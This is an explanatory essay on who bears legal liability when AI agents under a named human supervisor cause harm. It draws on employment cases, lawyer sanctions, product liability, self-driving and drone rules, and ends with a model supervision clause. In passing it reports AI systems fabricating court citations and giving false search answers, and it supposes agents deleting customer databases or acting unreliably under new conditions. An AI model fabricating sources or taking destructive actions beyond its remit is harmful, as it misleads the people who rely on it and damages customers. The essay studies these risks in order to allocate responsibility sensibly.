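Lord Summers accepted, citing *Lister*, that Reilly owed her employer reasonable skill and care, and that an employer could recover damages if an employee broke that duty. He added that employers seldom sue and that there are hardly any reported cases. He didn't think Reilly should have spotted the fraud from spelling mistakes and odd wording that looked suspicious only in hindsight. She also didn't breach her duty by clicking past a warning that her manager had ignored.

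The judge found that Reilly had committed one breach, by moving money between two company accounts to cover the last payments without anyone asking her to. She owed nothing for it, partly because such a loss wasn't a natural consequence of moving the money. Also, if she had asked for permission, she would probably have emailed the person she took for her director, and the fraudster would have said yes. A higher court upheld the result in May 2021, according to Lindsays' *Whaling fraud*.

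SCL's *Employees’ Contractual Duties of Care in the Face of Whaling Attacks* (2020) calls Reilly's case the first reported UK case on an employee's contractual duties when dealing with phishing emails. A Scottish court decided it, so it doesn't bind English courts, but it is the closest precedent for the payments manager. It suggests that who set the limit in her standing approval would matter a great deal. If the firm's directors chose the €500,000 limit and told her to sign, she was following her superiors, as Reilly was. If she raised it from €50,000 herself because the requests were a nuisance, that is more like Reilly's transfer between accounts.

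She is worse off than Reilly in two respects. Reilly was a junior employee covering for absent colleagues, and a court would expect more from a manager whose job is to supervise payments. The argument that the loss was unnatural would be weaker, since fraud is an obvious risk of letting software pay large invoices unchecked.

### Limits in Germany and California

German labour courts divide the loss according to the employee's degree of fault. For slight negligence, the employee pays nothing. For ordinary negligence, the court splits the loss between employee and employer, taking into account the employee's pay, how easily the work goes wrong and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. A grossly negligent employee usually pays the whole loss, but the court can reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to their wages. An employee who caused the loss intentionally pays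 in full.

In 2010 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the case of a cleaner at a radiology practice who tried to silence an alarm on an MRI scanner. She pressed the wrong button and shut down the magnet, causing tens of thousands of euros in damage. The court considered this grossly negligent but upheld a judgment for only €3,840, a year's wages from her part-time job. There is no fixed cap, so the payments manager couldn't count on the same treatment. But if she earned €70,000 a year and a court made a similar reduction, she would owe €70,000 rather than €400,000. The decision to give one person fifty agents would probably also count in her favour, because German courts hold employers responsible for risks created by how they organise work.

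The German rules also help with outside claims. If the customer did sue successfully, the manager could require her employer to cover whatever share it would have had to bear itself. Company directors generally don't get these protections.

California requires employers to indemnify employees for losses and necessary expenses that result directly from doing their jobs, including the cost of defending a lawsuit. Employees can't sign this right away, but it doesn't cover acts they believed were unlawful at the time. The duty is most useful when an outsider, such as the customer, sues the employee. In *Nicholas Laboratories v. Chen* (2011), a California appeal court held that it didn't require an employer to pay an employee's legal fees in a suit the employer had brought against him. California law also makes employees liable to their employers for a "culpable degree of negligence". In many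 other states, an ordinary employee's protection depends largely on the employment contract and the company's bylaws.

### Losing the job

An employer that dismisses an employee over such a fraud usually takes no further action against them and tries to recover its money from its bank or insurers, according to Withers' *CEO impersonation fraud*. Peebles, however, sued Reilly after dismissing her and demoting her line manager. BBC's *Employee who fell for £200k email scam feared she would lose her home* reports that she hadn't been able to earn a living in the four years since. Her partner and her mother also died in that time, so the case may not be the only reason. She had been afraid of losing her house over a debt that the court decided she didn't owe.

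Legal protection against dismissal is often weaker than people expect. In April 2019 an English company dismissed a man named Hind with immediate effect after a fraud. In *Mr J Hind v Househam Sprayers Limited*, Employment Judge Clark called him a victim of the fraud and expressed some sympathy. But Hind hadn't worked at the company long enough to claim unfair dismissal, and his claim for breach of contract failed. In most US states, an employer doesn't need a reason to dismiss someone.

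In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees, 43 percent said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026). In the same article, the employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe distinguishes being blamed from being disciplined. She thinks employers should treat AI like any other work tool. Discipline is fair if an employee had training and a clear policy but ignored them. That justification doesn't apply if the employee followed the policy, used judgement and checked the information but still made a mistake.

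By that test, the firm could fairly discipline the payments manager if its policy required a phone call for new bank details and she had told the agents to skip it. It would have a much weaker case if it had no policy, or if the policy told her to review everything. In an IBM survey of 1,500 heads of human resources, 41 percent believed that many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI. An employer that believes this about its own staff has less excuse for disciplining someone who failed to object.

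### Lawyers who signed

Courts have come closest to judging people for signing an AI's work in cases about lawyers. Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. Signing creates this duty, even if another person or an AI wrote the filing.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz researched a passenger's claim against an airline using ChatGPT, which invented several of the court decisions cited in the filing. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca hadn't read the cases. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, the two didn't immediately admit the problem, and LoDuca gave the judge a false reason for needing more time. The judge found that both had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty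 on them and their firm jointly.

*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) separates the drafter from the signers more clearly. Rudwin Ayala, a lawyer at the large American firm Morgan & Morgan, used the firm's own AI platform to prepare a motion in which eight of the nine cited cases didn't exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the lawsuit. Two other lawyers whose signatures were on the motion hadn't read it, and the judge fined them $1,000 each. Some judges consider fines too mild. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar, which licenses lawyers.

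These decisions are easy to apply too broadly. Looking up nine cases takes an hour or so, and the lawyers had no good excuse for not doing it. A judge might feel differently about someone who signed for 2,000 actions a day because an employer required it. The sanctions also depend on belonging to a profession. A software engineer who supervises agents usually has no licence to lose, but if the payments manager is a chartered accountant, her professional body could discipline her and might end her career.

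### A product law that leaves out lost money

The firm or its customer might prefer to blame whoever sold the agent. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes that easier for some victims. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defect even if nobody was careless, and can't avoid this by contract. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

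The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but under the directive a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption.

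None of this would recover the €400,000. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. Lost money counts only when it results from one of those kinds of damage. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase likewise warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) reports that the bank is also blocking outside agents that use customers' login details.

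If the agents had instead been managing a clinic's medication and had injured a patient, the directive would help both the patient and the supervisor. Under the directive, a third party's mistake, such as a supervisor's carelessness, doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. For the victim, at least, this is the opposite of a moral crumple zone. The manufacturer might still try to recover part of the money from the clinic under national law. Compensation can fall, however, if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was at fault. A sole trader injured by an agent that an employee was supervising could therefore receive less because of that employee's mistake.

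An employed supervisor isn't a manufacturer merely because her name is in a register. Her employer could be one, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or puts their own name on it. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. A freelancer who builds and sells agents could be personally liable as the manufacturer.

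Victims who have only lost money must rely on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring it back. Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law, while the centre-right thought the EU's AI Act was enough.

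Courts can also shift liability towards companies without a new statute. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) notes in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers themselves. A company that sells agents may well argue that supervisors could check the agents' work. But Google published the summaries under its own name, and a business that buys an agent and agrees to supervise it has accepted more responsibility than someone searching the web.

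### California's ban on blaming the machine

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail.

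The law doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't liable before. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, people in the state were already responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill", and a claimant still has to prove that such a lack caused the injury. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault.

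For the payments manager, this last right matters more than the ban. She "used" the agents, so she couldn't argue in her defense that the agent had changed the bank details on its own. But she could show that the firm gave her fifty agents and no time to oversee them, that someone else wrote the payment procedure, or that the developer's product accepted new bank details from an unverified email. AB 316 stops people from blaming the machine, but it doesn't determine which of them is liable. If the claimant sues only her, she has to gather the evidence against the others herself, and her employer and the developer hold most of it.

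California lets a claimant collect the whole of a financial loss from any one of the people legally responsible for it. If a jury found her 10 percent at fault, she could have to pay the full amount and then recover the other 90 percent from the firm and the developer. Her employer's duty to indemnify her makes this unlikely, unless the employer is insolvent. California courts, like English ones, are also often unwilling to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

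### Insurance and its gaps

Most of the €400,000 would probably fall on the firm and its insurers. Several kinds of policy might apply, and each has gaps. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, but many policies pay much less when an employee was tricked into sending the money than when a thief took it. Some pay only if someone confirmed the new bank details by phone. If the policy's limit for such tricks were €100,000, the firm would have to cover the other €300,000. An insurer could also argue that no employee was tricked, because the fraudster deceived an AI agent.

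Professional indemnity insurance covers claims by customers over bad work, and usually protects employees as well as the firm. It generally covers only claims made while the policy is running, which is why the surveyor in *Merrett v Babb* had no cover for a report he had signed years earlier. A supervisor who changes jobs depends on her old employer to keep its policy going.

Directors' and officers' insurance pays for the legal defence of a company's leaders. An employee who isn't a director or officer may be covered only in certain cases, such as when a claimant sues her together with a director. Being named in a register of agents doesn't make her an officer. Many of these policies also exclude claims that the company brings against its own people, so they wouldn't have helped someone in Reilly's position. Insurers typically pay to defend a person accused of fraud but can demand the money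 back if a court finds the fraud proved.

Some insurers now exclude AI from their policies. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for the professional and directors' policies a supervisor would depend on. Other insurers have begun selling cover specifically for AI failures. Whether the payments manager has any protection therefore depends on the wording of her employer's policies, which she has probably never read.

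### Likely and rare harms

The manager will almost certainly face an internal investigation and may well lose her job. Her reputation could suffer even if the investigation clears her, since a future employer is more likely to hear about the €400,000 than about how many agents she oversaw. She may also need her own lawyer once her interests and the firm's diverge, for example if the firm says she ignored its policy and she says there wasn't one. All of this can happen without anyone proving anything in court.

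She is much less likely to pay damages from her own pocket. The customer can more easily sue her employer, and employers seldom sue their employees. The shortage of reported cases is only weak evidence of this, because law reports don't include employees who give up a bonus or quietly agree to repay part of a loss. Still, an employer has little to gain from suing someone who can't pay €400,000. Prison is very unlikely for an honest mistake that causes only financial loss. Her legal risk rises sharply if people are hurt, if she lied about what she had checked, or if her employer is insolvent and uninsured.

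These judgements come from cases about other kinds of work. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes liability when an agent harms consumers as wide open. An individual supervisor's liability is even less settled. No court has yet ruled on whether a standing approval makes the person who signed it responsible for each payment made under it, or whether an employer can recover a loss from a supervisor who warned that the fleet was too large.

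## Rules and proposals that tie responsibility to capacity

Lawmakers and regulators have already decided who answers for self-driving cars, drones and banks. Some of their rules hold a person responsible only for what they could have done. A few also require the company to show beforehand that the person can do the job.

### The person in the driving seat

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, for someone who sits in a self-driving car, in a position to take control, while an authorised self-driving feature is on. With a few exceptions, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light.

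The main exceptions concern things within the person's control. The car can issue a "transition demand", a request to take over within a set time, and the immunity normally ends when that time runs out. The user-in-charge also loses it by walking away from an illegally parked car, or by tampering with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it shouldn't. The immunity does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user-in-charge can still face prosecution. Someone who takes over after the car has created a dangerous situation is protected from the consequences of that situation if they drive as well as a careful and competent driver would.

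Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that the Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. This company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is named on a register. A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee it.

The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because its immunity applies only in vehicles authorised to drive themselves, and Uber's test car relied on her to watch the road. Anyone who has to watch the car is still its driver. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, marketing restrictions that take effect on 7 January 2027 seem intended to help buyers distinguish self-driving systems from those that only assist a driver, like the one George McGee was using in Florida.

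However, a person who claims the immunity in a criminal trial must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that no transition demand had expired. The car's data is likely to be the best evidence. An engineer with a similar defence would have to prove that an agent never asked for help, which would be difficult without a complete log.

Nobody can use the immunity yet, because it depends on an authorisation scheme that has not been implemented. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation of the Act, including that scheme. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*.

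Transition demands would suit AI agents, which can stop and ask a person to decide. But a user-in-charge has only one car to take over. If ten of an engineer's fifty agents ask for a decision at once and each decision takes three minutes, the last agent waits half an hour for its answer. A rule that blamed the engineer for every late answer would recreate the problem the Act solves for drivers.

### One supervisor and many drones

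The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had to consider one person overseeing several aircraft. In August 2025 it proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. At present a remote pilot in command is responsible for a drone's flight. The lawyer Sarah Nilsson explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025) that Part 108 would move responsibility for safety from that pilot to the company. The FAA's reason, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), is that the pilot's role has shrunk as the industry has come to rely on technology.

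According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, flight coordinators would oversee the drones directly and intervene when necessary, while an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, training and compliance. Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

Section 108.210(b) is the provision most relevant to AI agents. In Nilsson's summary, a company may not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage, in normal conditions or in an emergency. There is no fixed number because the limit depends on the work, and the FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists separate caps on a company's whole fleet under an ordinary permit, at 100 active aircraft for package delivery and 25 for surveying. A company that wants more needs a certificate, which involves validation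 testing and closer FAA supervision. A delivery company with 100 drones and one coordinator would meet the cap but could still break the workload rule.

Part 108 still holds a named individual responsible. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the FAA as calling the operations supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority" over the safe operation of all the company's drones. The federal rule that makes airline pilots answer for their autopilots uses almost the same words, but a pilot is aboard the one aircraft they answer for, while an operations supervisor might answer for a hundred drones that other people are overseeing. That is fair if the supervisor can hire more coordinators or ground the fleet. If the company gives those powers to someone else, the supervisor could become a moral crumple zone under a rule meant to put responsibility on the company.

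The drone company DroneUp opposes dropping the remote pilot, because it thinks established aviation roles have kept people accountable for decades and "flight coordinator" is too vague a replacement. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the public comments, other companies and industry groups objected to coordinators' limited power to intervene, since they could give only high-level commands through an automated system and couldn't fly a drone by hand. A coordinator who can order a drone to land but can't steer it around an obstacle should answer for giving that order late, but not for a collision that only steering would have prevented.

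Part 108 is still a proposal. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final version since 10 July. The FAA's legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December. The final text may differ from the one companies commented on.

### Executives and reasonable steps

Under Britain's senior managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, a bank must record which senior manager is responsible for which part of its business, and regulators must approve the people in those roles. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can penalise the manager if it proves that they didn't take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken. An earlier version would have made managers prove that they had taken those steps, but Parliament replaced it before it took effect.

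Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB when the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. Failures began immediately and affected every branch and a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers. Services didn't return to normal until December. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main IT supplier properly. It found that he had not made sure that TSB kept reassessing the supplier's ability to do the work or got enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

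The regulator penalised Abarca for accepting too little evidence from a supplier when he was senior enough to demand more, not for failing to find bugs in software he hadn't written. An executive who relies on a vendor's sales presentation to decide whether one engineer can run fifty agents would be making a similar mistake. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, about 600 times his penalty, so the bank had not shifted the blame onto one man. Abarca settled in return for a 30 percent discount, so no tribunal tested the findings.

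Junior staff can also be held responsible under the regime. Most bank employees have to follow conduct rules of their own, including a duty to work with due skill, care and diligence. An engineer at a bank could therefore be held responsible for ignoring an alert even if an executive was also held responsible for the size of the fleet.

What counts as reasonable steps for AI is less clear. The Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI rather than write new ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers should have about the AI their firms use. Without such guidance, a cautious executive may collect documents from every supplier, which would be easier than finding out whether the engineer can stop an agent in time.

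### Competence, training and authority

The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing what a named person needs. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

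The duties fall on the organisations, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. An employee's lack of authority to stop the system is therefore evidence against the employer.

Htin complains that laws like this require oversight without ensuring that anyone has the capacity for it. This slightly understates Article 26, which lists several parts of that capacity. But neither article specifies how many systems one person may oversee or how long a review should take. A company could argue that a well-trained engineer with a stop button meets the requirements, even with only 10.8 seconds for each action. A regulator could reply that "support" includes enough colleagues. The Act does set a number of reviewers for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately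 before anyone acts on it.

These articles also leave out many fleets, because they apply only to uses the Act classes as high-risk. They generally cover agents that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but usually not agents that write software or pay invoices. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

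Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment and to decide when a person must approve an action, particularly one that is hard to reverse. It also recommends dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, and checking whether human oversight still works in practice. This check is more demanding than requiring a signature because a company has to examine what its reviewers miss. The framework is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

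### Paying without proof of fault

Other proposals would impose **strict liability**, under which a company pays for the harm its agents cause even if it took every reasonable precaution. The justification, known as enterprise liability, is that accidents are a cost of the business, which the company should bear because it also takes the profit. The EU's Product Liability Directive imposes similar liability on manufacturers, while these proposals would impose it on the companies that run the agents.

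The best argument for strict liability is that it gives companies a reason to limit the size of their fleets. Suppose each extra agent earns a company €20,000 a year but causes an average of €30,000 of harm to customers, even with every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes those precautions doesn't pay for the harm, so it gains €20,000 by adding the agent. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm and loses €10,000. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence law influences how carefully people do something, while strict liability also influences how much of it they do. A court could find that running fifty agents was negligent in itself, but it would first have to decide how many would have been reasonable.

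Strict liability would also take some pressure off the named person. A customer who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less reason to look for a careless employee. The company could still discipline that employee.

Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, which he argues would discourage innovation and could stifle open-source development, because developers would have to pay for misuse they couldn't foresee. He also thinks strict liability is better suited to products that stay the same after sale than to AI models, which change. These objections are stronger against strict liability for developers than for deployers. A company running fifty agents knows what it uses them for, can shut them down and can try to insure them, whereas someone who publishes free software may not know who is using it.

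A group at Harvard has proposed a middle course that sorts AI agents much as old English law sorted animals. Someone who kept a wild animal, such as a bear, had to pay for any injury it caused, however strong the cage. The owner of a tame animal, such as a dog, was strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) only if they knew that this particular animal was dangerous. Under the proposal, a company would always pay for harm by agents that can delete live systems. If an agent drafts internal memos, the company would be strictly liable only if it already knew that the agent misbehaved.

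The comparison with animals is useful because it makes liability depend on danger, which a company can assess before anything goes wrong. But an agent, unlike an animal, can in effect move from the dog category to the bear category when somebody changes its permissions. Agents would therefore have to be sorted by what they can do in a particular company, not by which model they use.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about an agent than about a dog. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, accept that past performance is legitimate evidence about software, but argue that organisations wrongly treat it as evidence of character. In their view, an agent that has behaved consistently under familiar conditions may not do so under new ones. If they are right, a company that gives an old agent new tools shouldn't be able to rely on never having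 seen it misbehave.

### A more specific duty of care

Htin's own proposal, in the online digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, keeps negligence but spells out how a company should design an overseer's job. The design would include "friction", such as making judges write down their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score and then reconcile any difference. The system should also show when an input is unlike its training data.

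Staff would also have to practise handling failures. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021. Its autothrottle malfunctioned, and the pilots didn't monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they couldn't recover. Htin argues that a hospital should be liable if it trains doctors to use a diagnostic AI but never shows them what the AI's errors look like.

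Following a recognised risk management standard would count as initial evidence that a developer had taken reasonable care. A Texas law already protects developers in this way. After release, developers would have to fix newly discovered faults, and deployers would have to report major failures and near misses to a central database. Once a fault had appeared there often enough, developers could no longer claim it was unforeseeable.

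These duties would make it harder for a company to defend itself by pointing to the person at the approval screen. But they mostly cover design and training, and friction takes time. If writing down an expectation adds two minutes to a three-minute review, a supervisor with six hours can do 72 reviews a day instead of 120. At a 70 percent detection rate, the 120 quicker reviews would catch as many errors as 84 perfect ones, so 72 random reviews would catch fewer even if friction made the supervisor perfect. Friction is worthwhile for the few actions a company most needs to get right, or if the company hires more reviewers. A duty of care for fleets would therefore need to cover staffing too.

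Htin justifies moving part of the burden to developers with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a developer could spend €200,000 on making its agent ask before deleting anything, while each of its 1,000 customers would otherwise spend €5,000 a year on extra checking. Making the developer liable would encourage it to make that change, which would save its customers a total of €5 million a year.

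Philosophers have reached a related principle by considering control instead of cost. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that people have meaningful control over an autonomous system only if it meets two conditions. It has to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and its actions have to be traceable to at least one person in its design or use who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Naming someone in a register doesn't satisfy the second condition if that person doesn't know what the agents can do. Calabresi's principle can assign responsibility to someone else, because the person able to take the cheapest precaution may be an administrator who has never thought about the agents. A good rule would give that administrator a reason to consider the agents.

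### The same fifty agents under two rules

In the earlier example, one engineer properly reviews 120 of the fleet's 2,000 consequential actions a day. Suppose one of the other 1,880 deletes a customer's database. The head of engineering chose the number of agents, and the engineer could neither change their permissions nor refuse to run them. We can compare who would answer for the deletion if a regulator adapted Part 108 to AI agents with who would answer if a court adopted Htin's standard.

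Under the drone rule, the engineer would be the coordinator and the head of engineering the operations supervisor. The company could not give the engineer more agents than one person can safely manage. If safe management meant reviewing every consequential action, the limit would be three agents. If narrower permissions and backups left each agent with only four hard-to-undo actions a day, one person could review those actions for thirty agents. Both limits are below fifty, so the company would have broken the rule when it assigned the engineer fifty agents, before anything was deleted.

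The limit also has to hold in an emergency. If all fifty agents misread the same instruction and the engineer needs a minute to stop each one, the last will keep running for fifty minutes. To justify even thirty agents, the company would probably need a single control that stops them all.

Htin's standard would apply only after the deletion, when the customer sued. The court would ask whether the company had designed the engineer's job properly and trained them for this kind of failure. If nobody could explain why the agent deleted the database, the developer would have to show that it had followed a recognised standard. The table compares the results.

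| Who | Part 108 adapted to AI agents | Htin's negligence standard |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Answers for ignoring a warning or failing to use the stop control, within a manageable workload | Mainly a witness, unless careless in a properly designed job |
| The head of engineering | Answers for staffing and training across the fleet | Their decisions are evidence against the company |
| The company | Answers for assigning too many agents, even if no harm follows | Pays if it neglected job design, training or monitoring |
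| The developer | Answers for meeting safety standards and for continuing safety | Presumed negligent if the harm is unexplained, unless it followed a recognised standard |

The engineer doesn't answer for the whole fleet in either column. But the customer could still go uncompensated under Htin's standard, because nobody was negligent if the company designed the job well and the developer followed the standard. Strict liability would make the company pay then. Part 108 regulates how companies operate and leaves compensation to other law, so it doesn't settle who pays.

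### Objections

These rules keep some personal risk. A user-in-charge who ignores a transition demand can be prosecuted for what the car does next, and Abarca paid a fine. The rules attach the risk to something the person could have done, so it can still change behaviour. A company that has to pay for failures can also reward its reviewers for catching planted errors. These incentives help answer people who favour personal responsibility and may worry that nobody will watch the agents if nobody risks anything by looking away. Their objection is stronger when the company underestimates the danger, because it will then neither watch the agents nor pay anyone else to.

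A company can also fake capacity on paper by writing "authority to halt any agent" into an engineer's job description and then punishing the engineer for using it. Htin's standard is vulnerable to this because it gives developers credit for following a risk management framework, which they would show largely through documents. The drone proposal is better protected because the FAA would approve operations in advance and companies would have to report any loss of control and any damage above $500. The regulator could then compare a company's promises with its record. No authority does this for office software. An insurer could do some of it by requiring a stop drill before covering a fleet, and Htin expects insurers to use premiums to push firms towards precautions.

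DroneUp's complaint about flight coordinators raises a different problem, which is that responsibility spread across a company may end up belonging to nobody. Britain is addressing this for self-driving cars by deciding in advance who answers first. The register will name a company for each authorised vehicle, and according to a government statement to the UK Parliament, legal responsibility shifts to that company while the vehicle drives itself. Under a separate Act of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car generally pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to wait while the companies argue. AI agents have no equivalent register, and a customer whose database disappears may not know whether to turn first to the firm that ran the agent, the company that sold it or the developer of the model inside it.

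## Drawing up the role and investigating failures

Few of the rules for cars, drones and banks apply to AI agents in an office, so for now the organisation and the person it wants to name as responsible have to agree on the terms of the role themselves. They should do so before the person accepts, while that person can still say no and nobody is looking for someone to blame.

Suppose a furniture retailer runs thirty agents. Twenty answer customers' emails and pay refunds, eight set prices, and two maintain the customer database. The retailer asks one of its team leaders to become their supervisor.

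### Matching duties to powers

She should first ask for a list of the agents, showing what each one is for, which systems it can reach, what it can change or delete, and whose login it uses. Whoever compiles it should copy the permissions from the systems' current settings, because people forget access they granted months ago. If nobody can produce this list, she has a good reason to refuse the role.

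She can then write down each duty, the power it requires and who has that power. If she lacks the power, the retailer should give it to her or move the duty to whoever has it.

| Duty | Power it requires | Who has the power now | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an agent's action to a customer | Seeing the full logs | The IT department; she sees only summaries | Give her access to the logs |
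| Keep each agent's access as narrow as its job allows | Changing permissions | The IT department | Move the duty to the head of IT |
| Stop agents that are causing harm | Stopping one agent or all of them | She can stop them one at a time; IT can stop them all | Give her a control that stops all thirty |
| Keep the fleet small enough to oversee | Refusing new agents | The head of sales | Give her the right to refuse |
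| Make sure there are enough reviewers | Obtaining staff | The head of operations | Move the duty to the head of operations |

If a supervisor is responsible for an agent's permissions but can't change them, it can be better to move that responsibility to the head of IT than to give her the power to change them. Changing permissions safely takes technical skill, and if she could widen an agent's access and then approve its actions, nobody would be checking her. She can still be responsible for telling the head of IT when an agent seems to have more access than it needs.

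Some software already divides the role like this. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes owners as technical administrators who configure an agent, and sponsors as the people accountable for its purpose and for reviewing its access. Microsoft requires every agent to have a sponsor at creation. According to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, a sponsor can disable an agent but can't change its settings or switch it back on. That is a sensible precaution if the owner responds quickly. If not, a sponsor who finds that an agent has too much access can only disable it, and may hesitate to do so if colleagues depend on it.

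A formal power can also be useless in practice. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* recounts a case from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the support they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had too many clients and too little training. Some managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they attracted attention from their superiors. Before accepting the role, the team leader should ask when somebody last stopped an agent and what happened to that person.

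### The appointment clause

The retailer's first draft reads, "The supervisor is responsible for all agent outputs." This doesn't limit how many agents she oversees or specify what she has to do. It also makes her responsible for work she will never see, and leaves her employer or a court to decide, after something has gone wrong, what "responsible" means.

A better clause is based on what she can review. Suppose the agents take 200 consequential actions a day, made up of 10 database deletions, 40 price changes that affect many products at once, and 150 refunds above €100. She has five hours a day for reviews, and each takes three minutes, so she can review 100 actions, enough for all 50 deletions and price changes plus 50 of the refunds.

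Reviewing the other 100 refunds would take five more hours, which would cost €150 at €30 an hour. If one refund in 100 is wrong and the average mistake costs €150, a reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors would save €105 a day. The retailer is therefore justified in leaving those refunds unreviewed, but it should say so in writing instead of leaving her to answer for the decision. The clause could read:

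1. The supervisor oversees the thirty agents in the attached register, with the permissions listed there, during her working hours. At other times, another named supervisor takes over or consequential actions wait. The company will not add an agent or widen a permission without her written agreement.
2. Each working day, she reviews every database deletion, every bulk price change and 50 randomly chosen refunds above €100 before the agents carry them out.
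3. These reviews cover about 100 of the agents' 200 consequential actions a day, and even a careful reviewer will miss some errors. The head of operations accepts that the other 100, all of them refunds, go ahead after automatic checks.
4. She may stop any or all of the agents if she believes they may cause harm. The company will not penalise her for doing this in good faith, even if she turns out to be wrong.
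5. If she can't complete the reviews, she tells the head of operations, who has one working day to reduce the agents' work, provide another reviewer or accept lower coverage in writing. Until then, unreviewed deletions and price changes wait.
6. The company will pay her legal costs and any damages she owes because of this work, and will not try to recover its own losses from her, unless she acted dishonestly or with gross negligence. This continues after she leaves.

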